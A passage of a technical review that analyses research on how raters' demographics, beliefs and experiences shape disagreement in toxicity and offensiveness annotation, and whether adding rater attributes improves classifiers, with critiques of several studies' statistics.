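The variance shares fit Wang and colleagues' other result, that belonging to the same group changes how often two raters agree by at most 3.1 percentage points. If a third of all pairs of raters disagree, an attribute that explains 6% of the disagreement should lower the disagreement rate by about two percentage points among raters who share it. The 3.1-point figure may be an overestimate, because it is the largest of many gaps and comes from test sets of only 77 to 150 texts.

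### Shares of all variance and shares of disagreement

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used a regression with an intercept for each text to measure how much all the recorded rater attributes together explain subjective judgements of language. Across ten datasets, these attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The same method explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, although the predictors there included political attitudes.

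These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Hu and Collier divide by all the variance in the ratings. That includes the differences between vile and harmless comments, which no fact about the rater could explain. Dividing by only the variance that the text doesn't explain gives the share of disagreement over the same text that attributes explain. In POPQUORN, for example, attributes explain 2.9% of all the variance and the text explains 29.0%. The other 71.0% is disagreement over the same text, and attributes explain 4.1% of it (2.9 / 71.0).

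| Ratings | Facts about raters | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement over the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | Demographic attributes | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity, 299 tweets rated by volunteers in 87 countries | Demographic attributes | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity, 626 tweets rated by Americans | Demographic attributes and attitudes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | Demographic attributes, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |

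The two datasets with the highest shares are also the two that recorded raters' attitudes. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, these include whether raters consider toxic comments a problem and who they think should deal with them. The 14.0% therefore covers more than age, gender and education, which probably account for only a small part of it.

Some of POPQUORN's 4.1% is also likely to be chance. Hu and Collier tried adding a term for each rater but left it out because the coefficients were very similar. Maurer and colleagues found the same, but similar coefficients don't guarantee that the explained variance is real. With about 16 coefficients and 246 raters, a regression would explain about 1.7% of the disagreement even if the raters' attributes were assigned at random. The true share for all of POPQUORN's demographic attributes is therefore probably between 2% and 3%.

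Disagreement in POPQUORN therefore consists of roughly 2–3% demographic differences and 24% personal strictness or leniency. The remaining almost three-quarters includes careless clicks and raters' reactions to particular comments, some of which may depend on the rater's demographics. A regression that applies the same shift to a group's ratings of every comment can't detect that dependence, but Maurer and colleagues found some effects of age and gender that varied with the comment's wording.

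## When the text concerns the rater: identity, beliefs and experience

Conservatives in the United States tend to find racist posts less offensive than liberals do, and posts with swear words more offensive. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found this by having the same people rate both kinds of post (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021). The differences partly cancel out in a sample that mixes both kinds, which may help explain why conservatives and liberals called about the same number of comments toxic in Kumar and colleagues' survey.

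### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

Sap and colleagues gave 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The other five contained swear words but insulted nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

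Raters said how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" each post seemed to them and how much it could seem so to anyone. Sap and colleagues averaged the two answers into an offensiveness score, and asked separately how racist the post was. Raters then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. In the one on racist beliefs, for example, they said whether they agreed that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

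The table shows correlations with offensiveness scores. The figures for gender and race are converted from Cohen's *d* (0.32 for gender and 0.30 for race). A dash means the association was not significant.

| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | .45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −.39 | – | – |
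| Conservative politics | −.37 | – | .17 |
| Traditional values | −.21 | – | .25 |
| Woman (vs. man) | .16 | – | – |
| Black (vs. White) | .10 | – | – |

Raters' racist beliefs account for 26% of the variance in scores for the anti-Black posts, politics for 14%, gender for 2.5% and race for 1%. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, so both groups found them clearly offensive. The shares would be smaller for a single post than for an average of five, but beliefs would probably still explain much more of the variance than demographic attributes.

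Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, a pattern that Orlikowski and colleagues use as an example to explain the ecological fallacy. But the two groups did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.14). The study had only about 80 Black raters, so it cannot rule out a gap of 0.3. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of .09).

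A second study was closer to ordinary dataset work. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing collections and had two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters rate each one. The 173 participants answered one question per attitude instead of a full questionnaire. Those with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. Conservatives found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was especially large for posts containing a slur many Black speakers have reclaimed.

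Conservatives and liberals no longer differed significantly on the anti-Black posts, and neither gender nor race significantly affected ratings of any type of post. This is weak evidence that those gaps are absent. Only about 35 participants were Black, so the study had less than a 40% chance of detecting a racial gap as wide as the one in the first study.

### Raters from the group under discussion

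*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether members of a group judge comments about that group differently. It used three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Of the 25,500 news-site comments, 8,500 mentioned African Americans, 8,500 mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 were chosen without regard to either group. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

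The table gives each group's odds of applying a label divided by the control pool's odds. Goyal and colleagues report the inverse ratios.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

In Goyal and colleagues' study, if the control pool called 30% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call 31% toxic. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the odds ratio for LGBTQ raters was 1.64, which would raise the same 30% to 41%. If that wider gap came from raters recognising attacks on their own group, the gap in Goyal and colleagues' study should have been at least as wide, because a third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people. Goyal and colleagues admitted only raters who got at least 75% of a set of screening questions right. This would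 have removed many careless raters, but also some who have a different threshold for toxicity.

These small differences are less certain than they look. The test of the regression has only three degrees of freedom, so the model cannot contain a separate intercept for each rater. Goyal and colleagues mention hundreds of raters, and if there were 600, each gave about 640 ratings. Even if lasting differences between raters made up only 5% of the variance, a fifth of the share estimated for POPQUORN, the true standard errors would be almost six times as large as the reported ones. Of the differences in the table, only the African American pool's greater use of "threat" would remain significant.

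The regression also combines all 25,500 comments, although the research question was about comments that concern the rater's own group. If the LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool only on comments about LGBTQ people, the odds ratio for those comments would be about 1.14 (1.045³). Differences in opposite directions also offset each other in an odds ratio. Goyal and colleagues found that, compared with the control pool, a group rated about as many comments more toxic as it rated less toxic.

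One of their example comments mocked the reluctance to call a white attacker a terrorist ("he's not brown enough for ya"). All five control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that the story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, but no control rater did. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while nobody in the LGBTQ pool did.

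In these examples, group members seem more likely to recognize which side a writer is on. A classifier trained only on the control ratings would learn to flag some comments that defend a group and to miss some that attack it by insinuation. But Goyal and colleagues picked the examples from the hundred or so comments with the widest rating gaps, and some of those gaps will be due to chance.

For about 12% of comments, the average ratings of each group and the control pool differed by at least a point on a four-point scale. Goyal and colleagues did not estimate how often this would happen by chance. If people in any group were equally likely to call a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", which are two points apart on the scale, the average ratings of two pools of five would still differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Most comments are less divisive than that, so chance probably accounts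 for only part of the 12%, and shuffling raters between the pools would show how much.

Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with these wide gaps mention an identity, compared with about 50% of the comments to which the two pools gave identical average ratings. But they had chosen about two-thirds of all the comments because they mention one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly above the share in the whole sample. The contrast mostly shows that comments without such a mention are more often bland enough for everyone to give the same answer.

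In a smaller study, *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021), White and non-White raters judged tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history, according to Goyal and colleagues' summary. This supports the idea that racial differences depend on the topic. However, Maurer and colleagues note that the study's regression had no intercepts for raters or tweets, so a few unusual raters could have produced some of the differences.

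### Race combined with gender

People who share one attribute may differ in others, and the combination may help predict their judgments. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) looked for such combinations in the DICES ratings. In that dataset, 252 people in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations with a chatbot, with 60 to 104 people judging each one. They decided whether the chatbot's last reply was safe, and safety covered misinformation and political bias as well as toxicity.

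In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one conversation in fifty, or about seven of the 350 in that part of the dataset. The history of lynching is an obvious reason to expect a racial difference here, but one example can't show how common such differences are.

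Homan and colleagues used a regression with intercepts for raters and conversations. They found no clear differences by race alone, except for a mixed group of seven people, and the differences by gender alone were uncertain. They found larger differences when they combined race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women's odds of calling one unsafe were about half those of White men. The dataset contains 24 East Asian raters, so the estimate for East Asian women probably depends on about a dozen people.

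The result for South Asian women has another possible explanation. Two of the three rounds of data collection recruited people in both India and the United States, and the third only in the United States. The regression includes race and the round, but not the country. If most of the South Asian raters lived in India, what appears to be an effect of race may be a difference between countries.

In the most striking estimate, Indigenous raters who left education after high school had 3.12 times the odds of comparable White raters of calling a conversation unsafe (95% interval 0.79 to 15.71). Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this may reflect a few individuals rather than a group. Homan and colleagues also counted a reply as unsafe if a rater answered "unsafe" to any of 16 to 24 questions. A rater who gives that answer freely will therefore seem far more sensitive to danger, and one such rater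 could noticeably shift a small group's average.

The combinations added little to the model's fit. The predictors other than the rater and conversation intercepts explained 28.1% of the variance without combinations and 29.7% with them. Much of that share may come from the round of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences in ratings. With the intercepts included, the model explained 60.4% in both cases. The combinations thus describe part of the differences between raters that the intercepts already accounted for, and would hardly improve a forecast for someone whose earlier ratings were available.

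The paper's conclusion about age is unusable because its text reports opposite effects. The results section links older age to fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to call conversations unsafe.

### Countries and moral values

These raters were nearly all American, apart from the Indian raters in DICES. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral values, including care (protecting others from harm) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination).

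People from the same region agreed only slightly more with each other than with people elsewhere. The gap was widest for raters from sub-Saharan Africa, who scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with outsiders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping people by their moral values gave less consistent results. Members of one group agreed more with each other (0.18) than with outsiders (0.12), while members of another agreed less with each other than with everyone else.

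Ratings differed more between regions for comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion than for other comments, even though Davani and colleagues had chosen most of the others because earlier raters disagreed about them. But a region's rating of a comment could depend on as few as three people, so some of these differences are due to chance.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion analysis of the same ratings, attributes 39.5% of the variance to differences between individuals, 2.9% to differences between countries and 0.7% to differences between regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. Adjusting for age, gender or economic status did not remove the regional differences.

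Davani and colleagues then tested whether moral values explain these differences. Care and purity were significant mediators, though their estimated effects were small. Within a country, a person who scored one point higher on care (out of 5) gave ratings 0.14 points higher. If care scores vary by about 0.7 points within a country, care explains only about half of one percent of the variance in ratings. The effect is reliable, since it appeared in both halves of Maurer and colleagues' split of D3CODE.

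Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national ones, but their data can't show which matters more. A country's average care score had no significant effect, yet its estimate, 0.27, was larger than the one for individual scores. It was also very imprecise, because there are only 21 countries.

### Searching hundreds of interactions

All these studies compare people or texts that researchers sorted into a few categories in advance. Maurer and colleagues instead used a regression to search for effects among rater attributes, more than a hundred measures of a text's wording, and combinations of them. They kept an effect if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

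No rater attribute passed this test on its own in POPQUORN or the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, but several interactions did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings given by older people more than those given by younger people. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

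Both patterns are plausible, but the models estimated hundreds of effects, 455 for POPQUORN and 677 for the hate speech data. With ordinary 90% intervals, about 45 of the 455 would pass by chance even if there were no real effects. Maurer and colleagues' model removes most of these false positives by pulling weak effects towards zero. Only seven effects passed in POPQUORN, though nobody knows how many of those are still due to chance.

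One interaction in the hate speech data is almost certainly a coincidence. Hindu raters appeared to react differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu raters had happened to receive such texts, and tended to rate them as not hateful. Such coincidences can easily occur with about four raters per text.

D3CODE allows a better check because it has enough raters to split into two groups that judged the same comments. About half of the effects that passed in one group also passed in the other. Any one of the 816 candidate effects is unlikely to pass twice by chance, so the repeated effects are probably real for those comments. The others may be false, or real but too weak to show up reliably.

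The interactions in POPQUORN and the hate speech data have not been tested even in this way. Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data and found no interaction between a rater attribute and a text's wording that appeared in more than one subset. The interaction between age and hateful words is therefore worth testing in a new study, but it is not yet a reason to treat older raters' judgements of slurs differently.

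### Asking whether the comment should stay online

In all three of those subsets, the two facts about the rater that best predicted toxicity ratings were whether they thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Maurer and colleagues suggest that such attitudes to particular comments may explain more of the variation than demographic attributes do, and recommend using them for content moderation.

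But "Should this be removed?" is nearly the same question as "How toxic is this?" The same person answers both about the same comment, one after the other, so a strong link between the answers is almost guaranteed. That link explains little about why people disagree. It also doesn't help forecast a rating, because a researcher has to show someone the comment to learn whether they want it removed, and could ask for the rating at the same time.

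The answers can still help explain how people go from judging a comment toxic to wanting action taken against it, since some raters would leave up comments they call extremely toxic.

The questionnaire on racist beliefs has a milder version of the same problem. One of the anti-Black posts asks why there is no white history month, and one questionnaire item says that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. Agreeing with the item comes close to saying that the post isn't racist. Care is a much more general value than either of these, and its link with ratings is correspondingly weaker.

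### Do beliefs explain demographic gaps?

Sap and colleagues published enough correlations for a rough test of whether racist beliefs account for the other gaps in ratings of anti-Black posts. If beliefs were the only link between race and ratings, race and ratings would correlate at .10, the product of the race–beliefs correlation (−.19) and the beliefs–ratings correlation (−.51). The observed correlation is also .10, so Black and White raters would hardly differ in a regression that controlled for racist beliefs.

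The result for politics is similar. Conservatism correlates at .70 with racist beliefs, so if those beliefs fully explained the link between conservatism and ratings, the expected correlation would be −.36. The observed one is −.37. For gender, the expected correlation is .07 and the observed one is .16, so racist beliefs account for less than half of the gap between women and men. About 40% of the gap remains after also accounting for empathy. All these estimates are rough, since even with 641 people a correlation of .10 has a margin of error of about .08.

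Race may still matter even if beliefs account for the racial gap in ratings. Growing up Black in the United States may lead people to different views about discrimination, and those views may make racist posts seem more offensive. Race would then affect ratings through beliefs. But the correlations would be the same if race had no influence on beliefs and both were linked to something else, such as where people live.

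The distinction doesn't matter for predicting a rater's judgements. Race adds little to a prediction that already uses the rater's beliefs about race, and it is a weak substitute for those beliefs because the two correlate at only −.19. The distinction does matter for deciding whose judgements a dataset leaves out. If race affects judgements through beliefs, a dataset with few Black raters also underrepresents the views they have formed through experience.

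The effect of experience itself is harder to assess, because most of these researchers did not measure it. Goyal and colleagues use group membership as a proxy for experience. Kumar and colleagues did ask whether raters had been targets of toxic content, and LGBTQ raters were still stricter than other raters who gave the same answer. Harassment, at least as measured by that question, therefore does not explain the gap.

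Correlational data can show whether an attribute still predicts ratings among people with the same beliefs, but not whether the attribute or the belief came first. Politics could shape racist beliefs, for example, or the reverse. Sap and colleagues' raters also filled in the questionnaires after judging the posts, so the posts may have influenced their answers. Researchers could test whether a belief affects ratings by trying to change it in a randomly chosen half of the raters and then comparing how the two halves rate the same posts. This would not show how people came to hold the belief.

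## Tests of prediction: adding attributes to a trained model

A regression describes existing ratings. To find out whether an attribute helps predict new ones, researchers have to train a model on some ratings and test it on others. The most direct test compares a text-only model with a demographic-aware model, which also receives the rater's age, gender or other attributes. Published gains from adding these attributes range from nothing to several percentage points. Much of that variation comes from whether the model was trained on other ratings by the same people and how good the text-only model is.

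Many of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged comments that raters called toxic, and recall is the share of the comments raters called toxic that the model flags. F1 is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic labels.

### Classifiers trained on one group's labels

The earliest studies trained one classifier on women's labels and another on men's, then compared the two, without giving either classifier information about the rater. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that had about ten toxicity ratings each. For every comment, they drew ten ratings at random from the women's and ten from the men's, allowing repeats, and averaged each set.

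Training classifiers on men's or women's labels made little difference to their performance. When tested on women's labels, classifiers trained on men's labels found 42% of the toxic comments and those trained on women's labels found 43%. When tested on men's labels, they found 46% and 47%. Both kinds of classifier, including those trained only on women's labels, matched men's judgements better than women's.

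Binns and colleagues say that both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women, but the number of raters may explain the gap. Only 29% of the workers were women and 56% were men, so a typical comment had ratings from about three women and six men. Drawing ten times from three ratings adds no new opinions, so the women's averages were noisier and harder for any classifier to predict. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did.

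The direction of the gender difference in this dataset is also uncertain. Binns and colleagues report that women's toxicity scores were 0.043 lower on average, and conclude that women found the comments less toxic. Excell and Al Moubayed, in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, found almost the same difference (0.048) in the same dataset but concluded that women found the comments more toxic, because the scale runs from −2 ("very toxic") to +2 ("very healthy"). Unless Binns and colleagues reversed the scale first, they probably misread the sign.

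Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, used ratings of whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. They avoided the imbalance by using only comments with at least six raters from each group. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers, drawing a new set of raters each time. The table shows average F1 scores.

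| Trained on labels from | Tested on the same group's labels | Tested on the other group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues found no significant difference for gender but highly significant ones for age and education, which they interpret as evidence that the groups hold different norms. However, the classifiers trained on over-30s' labels were slightly better than those trained on under-30s' labels even at predicting the under-30s' labels (0.858 against 0.853). The classifiers trained on less educated raters' labels were also better at predicting the labels of both education groups. These results suggest that different norms are not the main reason for the differences, since each group's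 labels should then be the best guide to its own judgements.

For a fairer comparison, we can take each set of test labels in the table and subtract the score of the classifiers trained on the other group from the score of those trained on the same group. The average advantage of training on the same group is 0.004 for gender, 0.008 for education and 0.016 for age. Most of the performance gap therefore reflects one group's labels being easier to learn from, perhaps because that group was more consistent or flagged more comments. The *p*-values, as low as 10⁻⁸, come from comparing repeated training runs on the same pool of raters, so they can't show whether other people over 30 would give similar labels.

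Excell and Al Moubayed found that classifiers trained on women's labels did 1.8% better than those trained on men's. They also trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict a rater's gender from a comment that the rater had called toxic. Half of these raters were men, but the model predicted "male" 67.7% of the time, especially for comments with offensive words. They conclude that such models amplify men's opinions. However, a model can produce this imbalance even if its probabilities are all close to 50%, as long as they usually favor "male" slightly. In the examples printed in the paper, every prediction of "male" has a probability of only 53% or 56%.

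### A layer for each group

Orlikowski and colleagues tested demographic attributes directly in their 2023 paper on the ecological fallacy. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' survey and reduced each rating to toxic or not toxic. Their baseline used RoBERTa, a language model that converts a comment into a list of numbers, followed by a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings.

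The demographic-aware model had an extra layer for each group between RoBERTa and the raters' own layers. To predict a 30-year-old's rating, for example, it passed the comment through RoBERTa, then a layer shared by everyone aged 25 to 34, then that person's own layer. A third model, the shuffled-attribute control, had the same extra layers, but the researchers assigned raters to groups at random. If larger size alone improves predictions, the control should improve too.

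| Raters | Baseline (macro F1, %) | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.50 | 64.94 | 65.24 |
| Doctoral degree | 61.93 | 63.79 | 63.27 |

Neither gender, age, education nor sexual orientation produced a significant gain. For the youngest group, using real age groups improved the score by about one point, but using random groups improved it by slightly more, so the gain is not evidence that knowing a rater's age helps.

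This test measures whether attributes improve the predictions of a model that already has a person's earlier ratings, about 17 per rater in the training data. In POPQUORN, two ratings by the same person correlate at about 0.24 after we subtract each comment's average. One earlier rating therefore explains about 6% of the disagreement over a new comment (0.24²), five explain about 15%, and 17 explain about 20%, while all the demographic attributes together explain 2–3%. If Kumar and colleagues' raters are similar, a single earlier rating predicts a new rating better than a full demographic profile does.

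In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) object that 17 ratings are too few to train a separate output layer, so the design may have hidden real gains. They also argue that single attributes are too crude. Their model combined eight, including politics, income and the importance of religion. On ratings from the same survey, it reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output layer for each rater.

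The objection is reasonable, but the new result is weaker than it looks. The text-only model in the comparison had a precision of 45.3% on test data in which 44.7% of the ratings were toxic, so it was barely better than guessing. Calling every comment toxic would have given an F1 of 0.618, higher than the score of either model without attributes. Zhang and Çöltekin used different texts for training and testing but did not separate the raters, and eight attributes together can often identify one person.

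### Profiles that identify a single rater

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses attributes to identify individual raters in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and the DICES safety ratings. The model received the text either alone or with added information about the rater: their age, gender, race and education; an arbitrary ID number; or both.

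When the test contained new texts but raters the model had seen in training, attributes improved predictions in all five datasets. Giving the model each rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, attributes hardly helped, even though a model that had learned how people with a certain background tend to rate should have been able to apply that to a new person with the same background.

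The explanation is that many profiles are rare. Seventeen POPQUORN raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree, so his profile identifies him as surely as an ID number. Attributes helped most for raters with unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for raters with common ones. Orlikowski and colleagues mention that people with rare profiles may also have had more distinctive experiences. Their data can't easily separate the two explanations, because two raters seldom share a rare profile.

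Group patterns could still exist despite the poor results for new raters. For offensiveness, the model trained on only 183 people. As in the POPQUORN regressions, a few strict or lenient people can shift a small group's average by as much as many of the estimated gaps between groups, which would make any real differences hard for a model to learn.

### Past ratings and survey answers

A rater's ID is useful only because the model has seen that person's ratings. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) again used Kumar and colleagues' data, and compared different kinds of information about the rater. These were seven attributes, such as gender, race and education, the rater's past ratings, and survey answers, including which social media the rater uses and whether they consider toxic content a problem.

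The table shows the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 4. Mistral and GPT-3.5 are language models that received the information in a prompt. The other two columns are for networks trained on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the same information.

| Information besides the text | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding | Large embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
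| Attributes | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus guessed attributes | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus real attributes | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Attributes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.04 when the model had only the text. Past ratings reduced it by 0.05 to 0.09. When the model already had past ratings and survey answers, real attributes reduced the error by only 0.01 in three of the four models.

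The large embedding model seems to be an exception, since its error fell by 0.08. But its results are erratic. Adding survey answers to past ratings made its predictions worse. Its error also fell by 0.03 when Jaggi and colleagues added attributes they had guessed from information about the rater that the model already had. Such guesses can't add new information, although they may make existing information easier to use. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence that attributes add new information.

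### Personal and group thresholds

A simpler way to personalise a classifier is to keep its scores and change the cutoff for hiding a comment. Kumar and colleagues tried this with the Perspective API. Instead of toxicity ratings, they used people's answers about whether they personally wanted to see each comment. Accuracy rose from 37% with one cutoff for everybody to an average of 68% with a separate cutoff for each person, which the paper describes as an 86% improvement.

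Cutoffs for demographic groups helped much less. Accuracy improved most for age (20.6%), followed by religion (10.8%) and gender (7.5%). It did not improve for politics or LGBTQ+ identity, and it fell slightly for race. The introduction gives a figure of 22% for demographic groups, but no gain in the results is that large. The results don't include education.

The 86% improvement is large mainly because the starting point was so poor. Kumar and colleagues chose the cutoffs to maximise F1, which favours cutoffs that hide many comments. The lowest of their best common cutoffs, 0.18, hides about 91% of the comments, and its precision of 35% means that people wanted to see nearly two-thirds of the hidden comments. These figures imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 64% of the time, almost as often as the personal cutoffs.

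They describe no separate test data either, so they apparently chose and evaluated each personal cutoff on the same twenty comments. Anyone who wanted to see all twenty received the highest possible cutoff, which is automatically right for that person. Reusing the comments inflates the result for personal cutoffs far more than for group cutoffs, which are based on many more ratings. Personal tuning may still be better than group tuning, as the results with rater IDs suggest, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

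### When attributes improve a classifier

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) studied when attributes are useful. They randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset into training and test data 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new raters. For each split, they trained a small classifier with and without attributes and calculated the difference in AUC.

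Cai and Zafarani measured disagreement over each comment with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all raters choose the same label and 1 if they split evenly across all labels. Adding attributes tended to help more when raters disagreed little in the training data and a lot in the test data. Their explanation is that a model learns group patterns more easily from consistent labels, but can use them only on texts that people disagree about. Gains were also larger with more training data and when more of the test raters' profiles had appeared in training.

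These four conditions explained only 19% of the variation in gains between splits. Disagreement is also hard to separate from the number of ratings, because a comment with one rating has an entropy of 0 no matter how divisive it is. A split may therefore show low disagreement only because it has fewer ratings per comment.

The next table shows two splits. In split A, average disagreement was 0.21 in training and 0.75 in testing. In split B, it was 0.26 in training and 0.24 in testing. The simple classifier uses a fixed summary of the text, while BERTweet is a language model that the researchers trained further on the task.

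| Split | Classifier | Text only (AUC, %) | Shuffled attributes | Real attributes | Gain over text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 | +1.28 |
| A | BERTweet | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 | +0.18 |
| B | Simple | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 | −0.01 |
| B | BERTweet | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 | −0.01 |

Shuffled attributes did not help in any of the four cases, so the gain of 1.28 points is unlikely to come from the extra input alone. But the gain appeared only where the text-only classifier was weak. On split A, BERTweet without attributes was 12 points better than the simple classifier with attributes. Cai and Zafarani call the simple classifier the more effective framework because it gained more from attributes, but BERTweet is the better choice for accurate predictions.

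### A correction for uncertain cases

If attributes help only with disputed texts, a model should use them selectively. Cai and Zafarani designed one that does this in four steps.

1. A text-only model gives each label a score. Training then freezes this model, so that the attributes cannot change how it reads the text.
2. The system calculates the text-only model's uncertainty, *u*, as the normalised entropy of its predicted probabilities. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give *u* = 1, and certainty gives *u* = 0.
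3. A gate turns the uncertainty into a weight between 0 and 1: α = σ((*u* − τ) / *T*). Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, τ is the uncertainty at which the weight reaches one half, and *T* controls how abruptly it rises.
4. A small network calculates a correction, *r*, from the text and the rater's attributes. The final score is the text-only score plus α*r*.

Suppose the text-only model gives a comment a 60% chance of being hateful, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.97. With one of their settings (τ = 0.55, *T* = 0.08), the gate gives the correction for this rater a weight of 0.99. If the correction is 0.5 in log-odds before weighting, the prediction rises to 71%. If the text-only model instead gives the comment a 95% chance, the uncertainty is 0.29 and the weight is 0.04, so the same correction raises the prediction only to 95.1%.

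| Test data | Language model | Text only (AUC, %) | Attributes added to the input | Gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 | 87.39 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | ToxDect-RoBERTa | 86.86 | 86.75 | 87.02 |
| POPQUORN | BERTweet | 71.55 | 73.94 | 75.71 |
| POPQUORN | ToxDect-RoBERTa | 71.68 | 71.46 | 73.73 |

The gated model's largest gain is 4.16 points, for BERTweet on POPQUORN. On the hate speech data, it gains at most 0.32 points. Cai and Zafarani attribute the contrast to POPQUORN's small number of comments and high disagreement, but the raters also differed. The hate speech test used new raters, whereas the POPQUORN test used people whose ratings were in the training data. POPQUORN is also one of the datasets in which Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes acted as an ID for individual raters.

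Shuffling can rule this out only if each rater keeps one false profile throughout. The false profile then still identifies the rater, so any extra gain from real attributes must come from their meaning. If each rating gets a new false profile, the profile no longer identifies the rater, and the extra gain could come from the real attributes' meaning or from their identifying the rater.

In a test on the hate speech data, the gate improved BERTweet's recall and F1 but not its AUC, which was 87.50 without the gate and 87.39 with it. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the correction separate from the text model. The correction helped most on disputed comments and sometimes made predictions worse on comments that all raters had labelled the same way.

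Cai and Zafarani found an even larger gain on POPQUORN with Qwen2.5, a small language model, but its baseline was lower than BERTweet's. Adding attributes to its input raised its score by 7.53 points, from 61.44 to 68.97, still below BERTweet's score without attributes.

### Individuals, groups and populations

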